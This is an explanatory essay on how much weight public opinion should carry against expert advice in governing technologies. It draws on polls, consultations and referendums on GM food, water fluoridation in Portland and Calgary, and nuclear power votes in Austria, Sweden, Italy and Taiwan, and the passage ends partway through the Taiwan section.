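# How much weight lay preferences should carry in governing frontier technologies

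## What lay preferences are and how much weight they can be given

A lay preference is what people without specialist training want done about a technology, as shown in polls, votes, consultations or protest. Governments sometimes have to decide what to do when most of the public wants a technology stopped or held back but most specialists think it safe or worth having. This disagreement has arisen over fluoride in drinking water, nuclear reactors, genetically modified (GM) crops, research on human embryos and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

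Lay and scientific opinion differ widely on GM food. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) reports surveys of 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society. It found that 88% of the scientists and 37% of the public thought GM food safe to eat. But as the public policy scholar Phil Ryan points out in *“Technocracy,” democracy ... and corruption and trust*, these were scientists in general, and nearly all of them know no more about GM crops than a layperson does. A National Academies review is better evidence of specialist opinion. According to Collins's *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*, the review found no persuasive evidence that the crops had harmed health or the environment.

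The public is sometimes less cautious than experts. In the same Pew surveys, it was 20 points more likely than the scientists to favour offshore oil drilling. People who disagree about a technology's prospects can also want similar policies. On AI, 56% of experts and 17% of US adults expected a good effect on the country over the next 20 years, according to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025). Yet similar shares of the two groups wanted more control and regulation, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

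### What a poll answer can express

Someone who tells a pollster that a technology is unsafe or should be stopped may be expressing a belief about facts, a value judgement or distrust of the people in charge. Decision-makers need to respond differently to each.

An error of fact is a mistaken belief about what a technology does or how likely a harm is, and evidence can in principle correct it. Specialists make such errors too. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, recalls that when experts at Britain's agriculture ministry assessed the effects of Chernobyl fallout on Cumbrian farmers' sheep, they failed to recognise what the farmers knew.

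A value judgement is a view about which outcomes matter, how much, and who may impose them on whom. Pew found that 89% of the scientists it surveyed and 47% of the public favoured using animals in research. A biologist knows more than most people about what the animals undergo, but that knowledge does not settle whether the benefit to humans justifies it. Many objections to technology concern imposed risks, which people did not choose and cannot easily avoid. A household may accept the risk of skiing but refuse a smaller risk from a reactor upwind without misjudging the size of either.

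Distrust is harder to see in the figures. In the Pew survey, 67% of adults doubted that scientists know enough about the health effects of GM food, although earlier research suggested that more than half of Americans knew almost nothing about GM food. *New Report Highlights Divide between Scientists and Public* (Discover, 2015) found this combination puzzling, but some respondents may have been judging the scientists rather than the food. Ryan cites a later Pew finding that about three in ten Americans thought a wish to help industry often influenced research on GM food. A leaflet about plant genetics will not change those people's minds, but rules on disclosing who pays for the research might.

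A single answer often mixes the three. Jennifer Kuzma, who studies science policy at the University of Minnesota, argued on The Society Pages that even what counts as "safe" depends on how one weighs different kinds of human wellbeing. A respondent who calls a food unsafe and a toxicologist who calls it safe may be applying different thresholds to the same evidence.

### Degrees of weight

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department, gave the subject its best-known scale. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight forms of participation by how much power they gave citizens over the outcome, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put attitude surveys and public hearings on the fourth rung, consultation, and classed it as tokenism when officials offered nothing beyond it, because citizens then had no assurance that anyone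 would heed them. She also conceded that a real ladder might have 150 rungs. For decisions about technology, six degrees cover most of the ground:

1. Ignored: the decision-maker gives the preference no weight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated moral objections to food from cloned animals as outside its task.
2. Measured: someone records the preference and nobody has to act on it. In September 2026, 64% of US adults told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.
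3. Consulted: the decision-maker invites views and reads them, but promises no more. Advice that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes for people who write to regulators, the NRC's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, includes the warning that "The comment process is not a vote".
4. Counted as one factor: the decision-maker weighs the preference beside safety, cost and law. The FDA's *Proposed Risk Management Plan for Clones and their Progeny* describes risk managers in general as dealing with social, economic, ethical and political issues as well as the science.
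5. Required for a licence: without public approval there is no permit. Under *ORS 469.597* of the Oregon Revised Statutes, a nuclear plant cannot get a site certificate until the state's voters approve it.
6. Decisive by vote: the ballot itself settles the policy. Oregon's voters made that licensing rule in 1980, when they passed Measure 7 by 53% to 47%, according to Willamette Week's *Ballot Initiative Would Pave Way for Rebirth of Nuclear Power in Oregon* (2025).

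A public judgement is binding if the decision-maker must follow it and advisory if the decision-maker need only hear it. It is advisory when it is gathered through consultation or counted as one factor among several. A licensing vote like Oregon's is binding only as a veto. The state's Energy Facility Siting Council must find that a proposed nuclear plant meets the legal conditions, including a licensed permanent repository for the waste, before the plant goes to a vote. Voters can block a plant that the council has endorsed but cannot license one that it has rejected.

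One proceeding can give lay preferences different degrees of weight, as the FDA's review of food from cloned animals did. The agency consulted the public on facts: its staff read all of the roughly 30,500 comments, and in response they added scientific references and rewrote passages of the risk assessment. It gave no weight to moral and economic objections, which it said it had no mandate to consider, even though 64% of consumers were uncomfortable with the idea of cloning food animals, according to a survey that Supermarket News reported at the time. The FDA's risk-management plan mentions ethical and political issues when it defines risk management, but limits the agency's managers to public health, science and regulation. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that the European Food Safety Authority judged the safety of food from clones while another European agency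 was responsible for giving an opinion on the ethics.

A moratorium, a temporary halt on a technology or on permits for it, can accompany any of these degrees. US producers voluntarily kept food from cloned animals off the market while the FDA reviewed it. The Department of Agriculture then asked them to keep doing so for the clones, but not for their offspring.

### The parties to a decision

Some experts have a stake in the outcome because they work for a technology's developer, meaning the firm, laboratory or public body that builds or deploys it. Independent experts have no such stake, at least in principle. Moore prefers to speak of "divided loyalty", because almost every expert answers both to peers and to a client, sponsor or institution.

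Ryan gives a case where the difference may have decided a vote. In 2005 a panel of 32 US government advisers considered whether the painkiller Vioxx should stay on the market. Ten of them had consulted for companies that made Vioxx or similar drugs, and nine of those ten voted to keep it. The full panel voted 17 to 15 to keep the drug, but the 22 members without such ties voted 14 to 8 to remove it. Ryan calculates that there was about a one in 200 chance of so lopsided a split if company ties had nothing to do with the votes. That does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire consultants who already think well of their products. But a government that wants independent advice has reason to care about either explanation.

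Elected officials answer to voters and can consider matters that a safety regulator cannot. Under a Finnish bill described by World Nuclear News in *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*, the government would judge whether a large nuclear project serves the overall good of society and report its decision to parliament. The safety authority's rules are separate. But officials do not reliably side with the public against developers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI systems have called for a slowdown, while President Trump has resisted one.

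Voters are not the same group as the people a decision affects. Children cannot vote, and neither can people who live near a reactor but across a border from it. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives the example of a vote in Stockholm, after which many argued that suburban residents who regularly commuted into the centre should also have had a say. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, describes it as the question of who should have a right to take part in which decisions, and argues that a democratic method is not enough if the wrong group uses it. In Oregon, the 1980 rule on nuclear power gives the vote to the whole state, whereas a 2025 bill in the legislature proposed putting a small-reactor demonstration project to the voters of one county, Umatilla.

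### Two positions

The technocratic position is that specialists should settle technical policy and that public opinion should count little where it rests on error. Few who hold it want scientists to run the government. Ryan reduces the issue to when elected leaders should rely mainly on expert advice and when they should follow citizens' current views. On the technocratic view, a majority's misunderstanding of a risk gives leaders reason to explain their decision better, but little reason to change it.

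The democratic-legitimacy position is the view that decisions imposed on everyone are justified only if citizens have had an equal say in them, even where experts know more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judging democracy by its results from judging it by something inherent in the method, such as its fairness when people disagree. People who hold this position judge democracy in the second way, so they can accept that voters will sometimes choose worse than a committee would. The position does not require a referendum on every decision, since citizens can also have their say through elected representatives.

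### Polls, consultations, referendums and citizen panels

Both positions need some way of finding out what the public wants, and the usual methods do not measure the same thing.

A poll's strength is its sample, which lets it estimate how the whole population would answer the same question today. If pollsters draw n people at random and a share p gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 2,140 adults in the September 2026 AI poll, that is 2.1 percentage points at most; the published margin is 2.9, because the make-up of a real panel and the weighting of its answers add uncertainty. The formula covers only random sampling error, not the effect of wording, which can matter more. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned and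 37% equally both. Pew rotated the order of the first two answers so that neither gained from coming first. The 52% and the 64% who say "too quickly" were answering different questions, and a respondent could give either answer without wanting AI development halted.

Respondents also answer with whatever information they have. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers ranked playgrounds for small children first; she thought they might have answered differently had they known that free prepaid health insurance was an option. An informed preference is what a person wants after hearing the evidence and arguments on several sides, and polls seldom capture it. The FDA made this point when it discounted polls on cloning. It cited research in which people's opinions shifted within a 10-to-15-minute survey once they received information. It also cited 1992 polls that predicted a fall in milk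 drinking if the agency approved a growth hormone for dairy cows. It approved the hormone, and consumption held steady the following year. The milk case is fair evidence against using polls to forecast shopping, but weaker evidence that the objections were shallow. In the case of cloning, the FDA made objections harder to observe by declining to require labels, though it suggested that shoppers who wanted to avoid clones could buy organic food.

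A consultation does not sample the population, because respondents select themselves. Of the FDA's 30,500 comments, some 17,500 were form letters and 13,000 were short messages, many of them apparently prompted by campaigning organisations. Only about 100 contained detailed argument. By the agency's count, retailers wrote 20 of these, companies and others working in cloning and assisted breeding 18, and consumer groups 11. Such a count shows who cares enough to write and who has the resources to write at length. The percentage of comments for or against is almost no guide to what the population thinks, which is why the NRC advises that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. A consultation can be better than a poll at turning up a fact or an objection that officials had missed.

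Referendums count real choices with consequences, but only the choices of those who turn out. If half the electorate votes and a measure passes with 53%, just over a quarter of eligible voters have supported it. The ballot also reduces the issue to a yes-or-no question, and politicians compete to control its wording. *Oregon Dems seek more control over ballot referrals* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Democrats in Oregon proposed changing how the state writes ballot titles and explanatory statements for measures that legislators refer to voters. Voters get more information than poll respondents do, through the campaign and, in Oregon, an official pamphlet, but they may not read it.

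A citizen panel is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which studies a question before giving its judgement. Of the four methods, only this one aims to find an informed preference. Harrison (1998), in *Democracy*, explains that people form better opinions by discussing a matter together than by simply voting on the opinions they already have. Harrison adds that this works only if the participants start from equal power and liberty, so it matters a great deal who picks the witnesses and chairs the sessions. Kuzma's focus groups on nanotechnology in food were not panels in this sense, but they suggest what discussion can produce. Most participants neither rejected the technology nor welcomed all of it, and would accept uses that improved nutrition or food safety for children and the poor.

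These panels are small. By the formula above, a random group of 100 has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so a 55–45 split among its members is weak evidence of which way a larger group would have gone after the same study. Members also become less like the public they are meant to represent as they learn more, so a government that adopts a panel's verdict may still face a majority that has heard none of the evidence.

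## Water fluoridation: local votes against expert advice

Water fluoridation, the addition of fluoride to a public water supply to reduce tooth decay, is one of the few public health measures that voters often decide directly. Between 1950 and 1967 American communities held 1,009 referendums on it, according to Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed the research for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Fluoridation lost 59% of them, although most major dental and medical associations strongly supported it at the time.

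### Grand Rapids and the early referendums

In the early 1900s a dentist in Colorado Springs noticed that many of his patients had mottled but unusually strong teeth, and linked their lack of cavities to natural fluoride in the local water. The US Public Health Service began to test the idea in 1945. As High Country News recounts, one community in each of four metropolitan areas added fluoride to its water and another did not. Grand Rapids, Michigan, began on 25 January 1945. Some residents had complained of skin rashes and weight gain earlier that month, before the city had added any fluoride. After five years the incidence of cavities in the fluoridated communities had fallen by more than half, and other towns started programmes without waiting for the planned ten-year test to end.

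Dental bodies backed fluoridation because the effect looked large and the method was easy. Evaluations published between 1956 and 1979 found 50–70% less decay in children's permanent teeth where the water contained fluoride. Supporters preferred fluoridating water to fluoride tablets or treatment by a dentist because it cost less and required no effort from the people who drank it (Martin, 1989, *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*).

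State and local governments in the United States decide whether to fluoridate water, and in many states citizens can force a public vote. Councils also handed the question to voters to avoid a fight, often after opponents had flooded them with letters and petitions. From 1980 to 1988 voters approved fluoridation in 36% of 150 referendums, while councils and other governing bodies approved it in about three in four of their decisions. In 2000 councils and boards approved it in ten of eleven votes, while voters rejected it in 14 of 23 ballot measures. These results are hard to compare because a town where nobody objected had little reason to hold a referendum, so the ballots probably came disproportionately from places where opposition was already strong.

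### Why fluoridation kept losing

Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal published the largest study of the pattern in 1969. They compared how more than 700 cities had handled fluoridation, taking into account each city's population and form of government. Cities whose partisan governments gave residents little say in decisions were the most likely to adopt it. Nonpartisan systems, which made it easier for citizens to take part, more often led to referendums, and fluoridation lost most of them. Stable blue-collar cities accepted fluoridation most readily, while the most educated communities had the most trouble with it. This counted against a popular theory that opponents were powerless, alienated people striking at authority. The researchers concluded that broad participation "spells defeat to fluoridation", though they thought this might be acceptable in return for a government that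 did other good things.

Their data showed which kinds of city adopted fluoridation, but not why a given voter opposed it. In 1968 the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky tried to explain why polls taken before a campaign often showed large majorities in favour, yet the vote then went heavily the other way. He argued that during the campaign voters heard people with apparent expertise on both sides, and most could not tell that the American Dental Association had more authority than a body with a similar-sounding name. They noticed only that experts disagreed, and chose the option that seemed to carry no new risk. Sapolsky took this as evidence that citizens should not decide such policies directly.

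Martin replied that nearly all of this research assumed the science was settled and then looked for what was wrong with the opponents. But some scientists had published detailed criticism. A 1960 book by Philip Sutton found faults in the methods of each of the classic North American trials, and Martin could not find one social scientist writing on fluoridation who cited it. Martin also examined a 1977 Massachusetts survey that rated opponents as misinformed. To score well, respondents had to agree that fluoridation could cut children's cavities by 50–60% and disagree that its long-term effects "have not been thoroughly tested", though some reputable scientists would have given the opposite answers.

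Martin's other argument concerned Europe, where governments mostly decided the matter administratively after hearing from experts who included supporters of fluoridation. Most of the governments that had tried it stopped, though Ireland was an exception. If voters' confusion were the main obstacle, fluoridation should have done well wherever officials decided alone. The European record shows that taking a decision away from voters need not produce the result American dentists wanted, though it does not overturn the finding about American cities. Martin accepted that the major dental and medical authorities uniformly favoured fluoridation and that many opponents were confused, and claimed only that some had reasonably said no after weighing a small and uncertain risk against a benefit available by other means.

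Referendum results have since become less one-sided, though it is unclear by how much. Supporters won 19 of 32 referendums between 1989 and 1994. The American Dental Association's *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) states that votes in the United States "are more often successful than not", but gives no count. It reports that the share of people on public water systems who receive fluoridated water rose from 65% in 2000 to 72.3% in 2022, but that growth could have come from council decisions as easily as from votes. The association blames defeats on low turnout, confusing ballot wording, scare tactics and health professionals' lack of campaign skills, but does not list the possibility that voters understood the proposal and disliked it.

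### Portland, 2013

Portland, Oregon, was the largest American city without fluoridated water when its council voted 5–0 in September 2012 to add it. Voters had rejected the idea in 1956, 1962 and 1980. The Portland Mercury (2013) reported that the proposal reached the council after meetings that did not appear on official city calendars. Opponents gathered more than 33,000 signatures to force a referendum, which the council moved from May 2014 to May 2013. Commissioners said they wanted to resolve the question quickly, but according to Willamette Week's *Portland Voters Soundly Reject Fluoride* (2013), opponents suspected them of trying to slip the measure past voters.

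Portland voters rejected fluoridation by 99,880 votes (60.58%) to 65,004 (39.42%), according to the Portland City Auditor's *Certify abstract of votes cast, results of Municipal Non-Partisan Special Election* (2013). Money did not explain the result, since supporters spent $889,038 and opponents $300,396, or about $13.70 for each yes vote and $3.00 for each no, according to Willamette Week's *Fluoride Campaign Spent $889,000 to Lose by 20 Points* (2013). Low turnout did not explain it well either, since 42% voted, more than in either of the previous two special elections.

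The campaign went as Sapolsky had described. Alejandro Queral, co-chair of the campaign in favour, saw support fall from over half to well under half. Kim Kaminski, the opposition's leader, told High Country News that new science had raised questions and that caution was best. Opponents cited a National Academy of Sciences report on possible harm to bones and intelligence, but the paediatrician Philip Wu pointed out that its authors had said their work did not concern water fluoridation. Opponents also warned of arsenic and lead in the additive, but tests had found both at levels far below those that regulators considered unsafe.

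Other reasons for voting no had little to do with toxicology. Supporters argued that fluoridation would help poor and minority children most, but the local chapter of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People opposed it. The campaign in favour had given $143,000 to seven minority organisations that endorsed it. The state health authority released a survey of children's teeth three months late, and the results undercut talk of a worsening crisis, because the share of six- to nine-year-olds who had had cavities had fallen from 64% in 2007 to 52% in 2012. Kaminski thought even some people who might have supported fluoridation wanted to step back after the council "just rammed it through". Voters were not indifferent to children, since three-quarters of them renewed a tax levy to prevent child abuse and hunger on the same ballot.

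A yes-or-no ballot cannot show how many of the 99,880 were mistaken about the risk, how many objected to compulsion and how many distrusted the council. Wu thought these motives worked together. Once opponents raised doubts about the science, he said, people began to talk about values that might take precedence over it.

### Calgary, 2011 to 2025

Calgary's elected council ended fluoridation, and a public vote led to its return. The City of Calgary lists four votes against fluoridation between 1957 and 1971, then votes in favour in 1989 and 1998. The city fluoridated its water from 1991. According to Healthy Debate's *Calgary fluoride battle isn't over* (2025), the council stopped in 2011, when the equipment had reached the end of its life, without holding a plebiscite. Provincial law no longer required one. The council held an advisory plebiscite in 2021, in which 62% voted to resume fluoridation,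 and ordered its return a month later. Rebuilding the equipment cost C$28.1 million, nearly three times the first estimate, and fluoridation resumed on 30 June 2025.

The interruption allowed researchers to compare Calgary with Edmonton, which has fluoridated its water since 1967. *Fluoridation cessation and oral health equity* (McLaren, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) used dental examinations of Grade 2 pupils, who are about seven years old. Each survey covered different children, drawn from random samples of schools. The analysis included no 2009/10 survey for Edmonton.

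| Grade 2 children | Calgary 2009/10 (before the stop) | Calgary 2013/14 | Calgary 2018/19 | Edmonton 2013/14 | Edmonton 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the sample | 557 | 3,230 | 2,649 | 2,304 | 2,600 |
| At least one primary tooth decayed, extracted or filled | 52.7% | 56.6% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| Average number of such teeth | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Untreated decay in two or more teeth | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 21.5% |

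Between the 2013/14 and 2018/19 surveys, the share of children with decay in their primary teeth rose by 8.2 percentage points in Calgary and fell by 3.6 in Edmonton. Most of the Calgary children in the later survey were born around or after the time the city stopped fluoridating its water, so they had drunk little or no fluoridated water there, while those in the earlier survey had drunk it in their first years. Children with the least access to dental care seem to have been harmed most. The link between having no dental insurance and having untreated decay was nearly twice as strong in Calgary in 2018/19 as it was before fluoridation stopped.

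The comparison has weaknesses. According to *Comments on recent community water fluoridation studies*, decay in Calgary was already rising by 2010, before the council acted, although it then rose faster. The response rate in 2009/10 was 81%, but in 2018/19 fewer than half the sampled Calgary schools took part, and fewer than half the pupils in those schools. The researchers weighted the results to correct for this, but weighting may miss differences between families who agree to a dental examination and those who do not. Untreated decay remained more common in Edmonton. Critics objected that an earlier paper had left out the 2009/10 figures. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues (2017), in *Fluoridation cessation*, replied that the paper analysed individual tooth surfaces, which the 2009/10 survey had not recorded, and that they had published the other figures elsewhere. Despite these limits,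 the evidence favours the view that stopping fluoridation did harm, and the 2018/19 gap of about one tooth per child is large.

### Treatment without consent

A person can accept the dental evidence and still object that a government should not put a treatment into water that people cannot easily avoid drinking. Opponents call this mass medication and distinguish it from chlorination, which treats the water rather than the people who drink it. The objection is a value judgement, so a better study of tooth decay would not answer it. American courts have upheld fluoridation as constitutional, which settles whether it is lawful but not whether governments should do it.

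Defenders can reply that nobody can obtain individual consent for a shared water supply. The household that wants fluoride and the neighbour who does not get the same water, and leaving fluoride out also decides the matter for both. Defenders can add that the burdens are unequal, because an adult who objects can buy a filter that removes fluoride, while a seven-year-old whose parents cannot afford a dentist has no comparable remedy. Calgary's figures for uninsured children support the second point.

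Martin answered that tablets, fluoridated salt and fluoridated school milk all reduce or remove the compulsion. Supporters of water fluoridation point out that it is hard to get people to keep taking tablets. The reply to the objection against compulsion therefore depends on facts, even though the objection itself does not. The case for overriding objectors is stronger if fluoridated water protects children whom voluntary methods miss, and weaker if nearly everyone already gets fluoride from toothpaste.

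The objection that each person must agree to treatment also applies to fluoridation that a majority has approved, because the 62% who voted for it in Calgary could not consent on behalf of the other 38%. People who hold this view have no more reason to accept a referendum than a council vote. Those who use it to demand a local ballot are relying on a different principle, that the community should decide together.

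### How expert opinion moved

Experts have since reduced their estimate of the benefit. By 2001 the CDC put the reduction in decay from fluoridated water at 18–40%, well below the 50–60% that the Massachusetts survey had counted as correct. Chadwick and colleagues attribute the change mainly to fluoride from other sources, such as toothpaste, and to food and drink made with fluoridated water and sold elsewhere. In a 2024 review of studies done after 1975, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, estimated that starting fluoridation spared children an average of about a quarter of one decayed, missing or filled primary tooth, with a margin of uncertainty that included no benefit. That estimate comes from a few studies of places that began fluoridating, so it does not directly contradict the larger gap in Calgary, which stopped.

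Concern about fluoride's effect on the developing brain also gained support. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program (NTP) concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride exposure equivalent to drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L) is associated with lower IQ in children. Fluoridated water in the United States contains 0.7 mg/L, and the NTP said it had too little evidence to tell whether that level affects IQ. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* reports that, among more than 2,500 US children, higher exposure before birth from public drinking water was associated with lower scores for fluid cognition, the ability to reason about new problems. This association does not establish that fluoride caused the lower scores.

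In 2016 the advocacy group Food & Water Watch and others filed a citizen petition asking the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water. The agency refused and they sued. On 24 September 2024 federal judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L poses an unreasonable risk to health and ordered the EPA to respond with regulation.

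Chen based the ruling on a safety margin, without finding it certain that water at 0.7 mg/L lowers IQ. Under the EPA's usual approach, people's exposure should be no more than a tenth of the level at which harm appears, because some people are more sensitive than others. Water at 0.7 mg/L is too close to the levels associated with harm to meet that test. The NTP and Chen could reach different-sounding conclusions from much the same research because the NTP described what the evidence showed, while Chen asked whether the gap between exposure and harm was wide enough to satisfy the law. How wide that gap should be is partly a judgement about caution, much like the one Portland's voters had made in a less disciplined way.

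The American Dental Association and 12 other groups urged the EPA to appeal the ruling, accusing the court in a letter of a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the research (ADA News, *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride*, 2025). The EPA did appeal, but on procedural grounds. On 21 May 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the ruling in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* because Chen had taken control of the case from the parties. After the first trial, in 2020, both sides had asked him to decide on the existing evidence. He instead waited a year and a half for further studies and the NTP's report, then held a second trial. The appeal judges told the district court to rule on the first trial record alone and to reconsider whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

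The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether 0.7 mg/L is safe. Michael Connett, the plaintiffs' lawyer, pointed out that the EPA had not challenged Chen's factual finding of risk, according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* (2026). The rules of litigation now require the district court to judge the danger without the government's most thorough review of it. In August the plaintiffs told the Supreme Court that they were still asking the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence on standing the district court could consider. Justice Elena Kagan extended their deadline for seeking Supreme Court review to 18 October 2026, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

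### The state bans and the federal review

Utah and Florida banned fluoridation without waiting for the courts. Utah's law, the first statewide ban, took effect in May 2025, and Florida's followed in July. Both laws took the choice away from local councils and voters, and Utah's overrode voters in Salt Lake and Davis counties, who had approved fluoridation in 2000. Both legislatures acted against the advice of the dental profession, and towns that want to follow that advice no longer can. Critics of the early referendums had assumed that legislatures would follow expert advice more closely than local electorates did.

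The federal government may narrow the choice further. The EPA declined in July 2024 to revise its limit on fluoride in drinking water. In April 2025 it announced a new review alongside Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of fluoridation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Fluoride the Only Chemical Trump's EPA Will Strictly Regulate?*. The agency describes the review as a priority under the Trump administration's commitment to "Make America Healthy Again" (Water Online, *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*, 2026). This political interest gives supporters of fluoridation grounds for the kind of distrust that opponents felt in Portland, though it does not show that the review will be biased.

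Under the EPA's *Fluoride Toxicity Assessment Protocol* (2026), published on 3 August, the agency will grade the existing studies and model how the body absorbs and removes fluoride. It will then estimate a reference dose, the amount a person could swallow every day for a lifetime without likely harm. The assessment covers two hazards to children: effects on the developing brain, and dental fluorosis, which discolours or pits tooth enamel. It does not weigh those hazards against the decay that fluoride prevents. Before completing the assessment, the EPA must publish a draft for public comment and outside scientific review. If the agency then set a drinking-water limit below 0.7 mg/L, no American town could fluoridate at the present level, whatever its voters or dentists wanted.

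## Nuclear power: national referendums and Germany's phase-out

In a fluoridation referendum, a town votes on its own water. National referendums on nuclear power involve larger sums, and waste that will outlast every voter. Austria, Sweden, Italy and Taiwan have each held at least one, while Germany closed all its reactors without a referendum.

### Austria, 1978

Austria built a complete nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, before deciding whether to use it. In 1976 and 1977 the government staged public debates between scientists for and against nuclear power, and opposition grew. In 1978 parliament passed a law allowing the plant to start, with only the governing Social Democrats in favour. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the law to a referendum on 5 November. Voters rejected it by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, or 50.5% to 49.5%, and the reactor never started.

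Some of the votes against had little to do with reactors. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. He stayed in office after losing, and his party won an absolute majority the following spring.

The result required parliament only to drop that one law, but in December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power stations altogether, and in 1999 it put the ban into constitutional law. The owners kept Zwentendorf in working order for some years in the hope of a reversal, then gave up. The policy has lasted 48 years because later parliaments, with much broader agreement, kept renewing a decision that voters had made by a margin of less than one percentage point.

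### Sweden, 1980

Sweden's referendum followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Olof Palme, the leader of the Social Democrats, had resisted a vote and accepted one within days of the accident. On 23 March 1980 voters chose among three "lines":

| Option | Main backers | Proposal | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use at most 12 reactors, including those under construction, and phase them out as electricity needs, jobs and welfare allow | 18.9% |
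| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, plus energy saving and public ownership of future large power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Build no more reactors and close the six in operation within ten years | 38.7% |

No option in Sweden's nuclear referendum would have kept nuclear power indefinitely, so nearly 97% of voters endorsed a phase-out, and the other 3.3% cast blank ballots. But 58% chose an option that let Sweden double its reactor fleet first, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each claim a majority.

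Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power was advisory. Parliament responded by setting 2010 as the closing date for the reactors, although that date had not appeared on any ballot paper, and dropped the deadline in 1997. The state forced two reactors at Barsebäck to close, in 1999 and 2005, and owners closed four more by the end of 2020, mainly because the reactors were losing money. In 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors, and in 2023 it removed the limits on how many they could build and where. Parliament made both changes without another referendum.

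### Italy, 1987 and 2011

Italian voters can use a referendum to repeal all or part of a law but not to propose a new one. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl accident, they voted on three questions about nuclear power. They repealed the state's power to choose a plant site when local councils failed to agree on one, the payments to municipalities that hosted plants, and the national electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. About 80% voted for repeal (Vinciguerra, 2026, *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum*). The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power and had shut every reactor by 1990, although none of the questions concerned closing a plant.

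Silvio Berlusconi's government later passed laws to bring nuclear power back. Opponents had already secured a referendum on them when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. The government suspended its programme and rewrote the law, partly to avoid the vote, but Italy's highest court of appeal ruled that the referendum would apply to the new text. In June about 94% voted for repeal, on a turnout of roughly 55%.

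Italy is now trying again to bring back nuclear power. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that delegates the writing of new nuclear rules to the government. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law does not authorise any plant or choose a site. The government has 12 months after the law takes effect to issue decrees on technology, licensing and waste. The environment minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, expects the first plants in 2033 or 2034.

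Pichetto Fratin says the plan is not a return to the past, and the government has stressed small modular reactors, which are still in development. The argument is that the earlier referendums did not concern this technology because it is new. This is partly convincing, since the reactors would be different, but they would still produce radioactive waste, and Italy has no national repository for the waste it already has.

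The age of the votes is a better argument, since no Italian under 57 could have voted in 1987 and none under 33 in 2011. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* concludes that returning to nuclear power does not violate the constitution but that the precedent carries weight. Opponents may also ask for another referendum, which Euronews' *Italia, ok definitivo al nucleare* (2026) treats as an open question.

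### Taiwan, 2018 to 2026

Nuclear power divides Taiwan's main parties. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed it since its founding in 1986, partly on environmental grounds and partly as a challenge to the Kuomintang (KMT), the authoritarian ruling party of the time, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). KMT governments had built all six of the island's working reactors. The DPP returned to power in 2016 and amended the Electricity Act to require every reactor to stop by 2025.

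Voters have since answered four national questions on the subject. Under the Referendum Act, quoted in International IDEA's *Are referendum results binding?*, a proposal passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of all eligible voters.

| Vote | Proposal | Yes | No | Yes votes as share of electorate | Same day as nationwide elections? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
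| November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline | 5,895,560 | 4,014,215 | 30% | Yes | Passed |
| December 2021 | Start up the unfinished Fourth Nuclear Power Plant | 3,804,755 | 4,262,451 | 19% | No | Failed |
| August 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant if the authorities approve it and confirm it is safe | 4.34 million | 1.51 million | 22% | No | Failed |
| November 2026 | Abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 7,434,677 | 4,557,768 | 37% | Yes | Passed |

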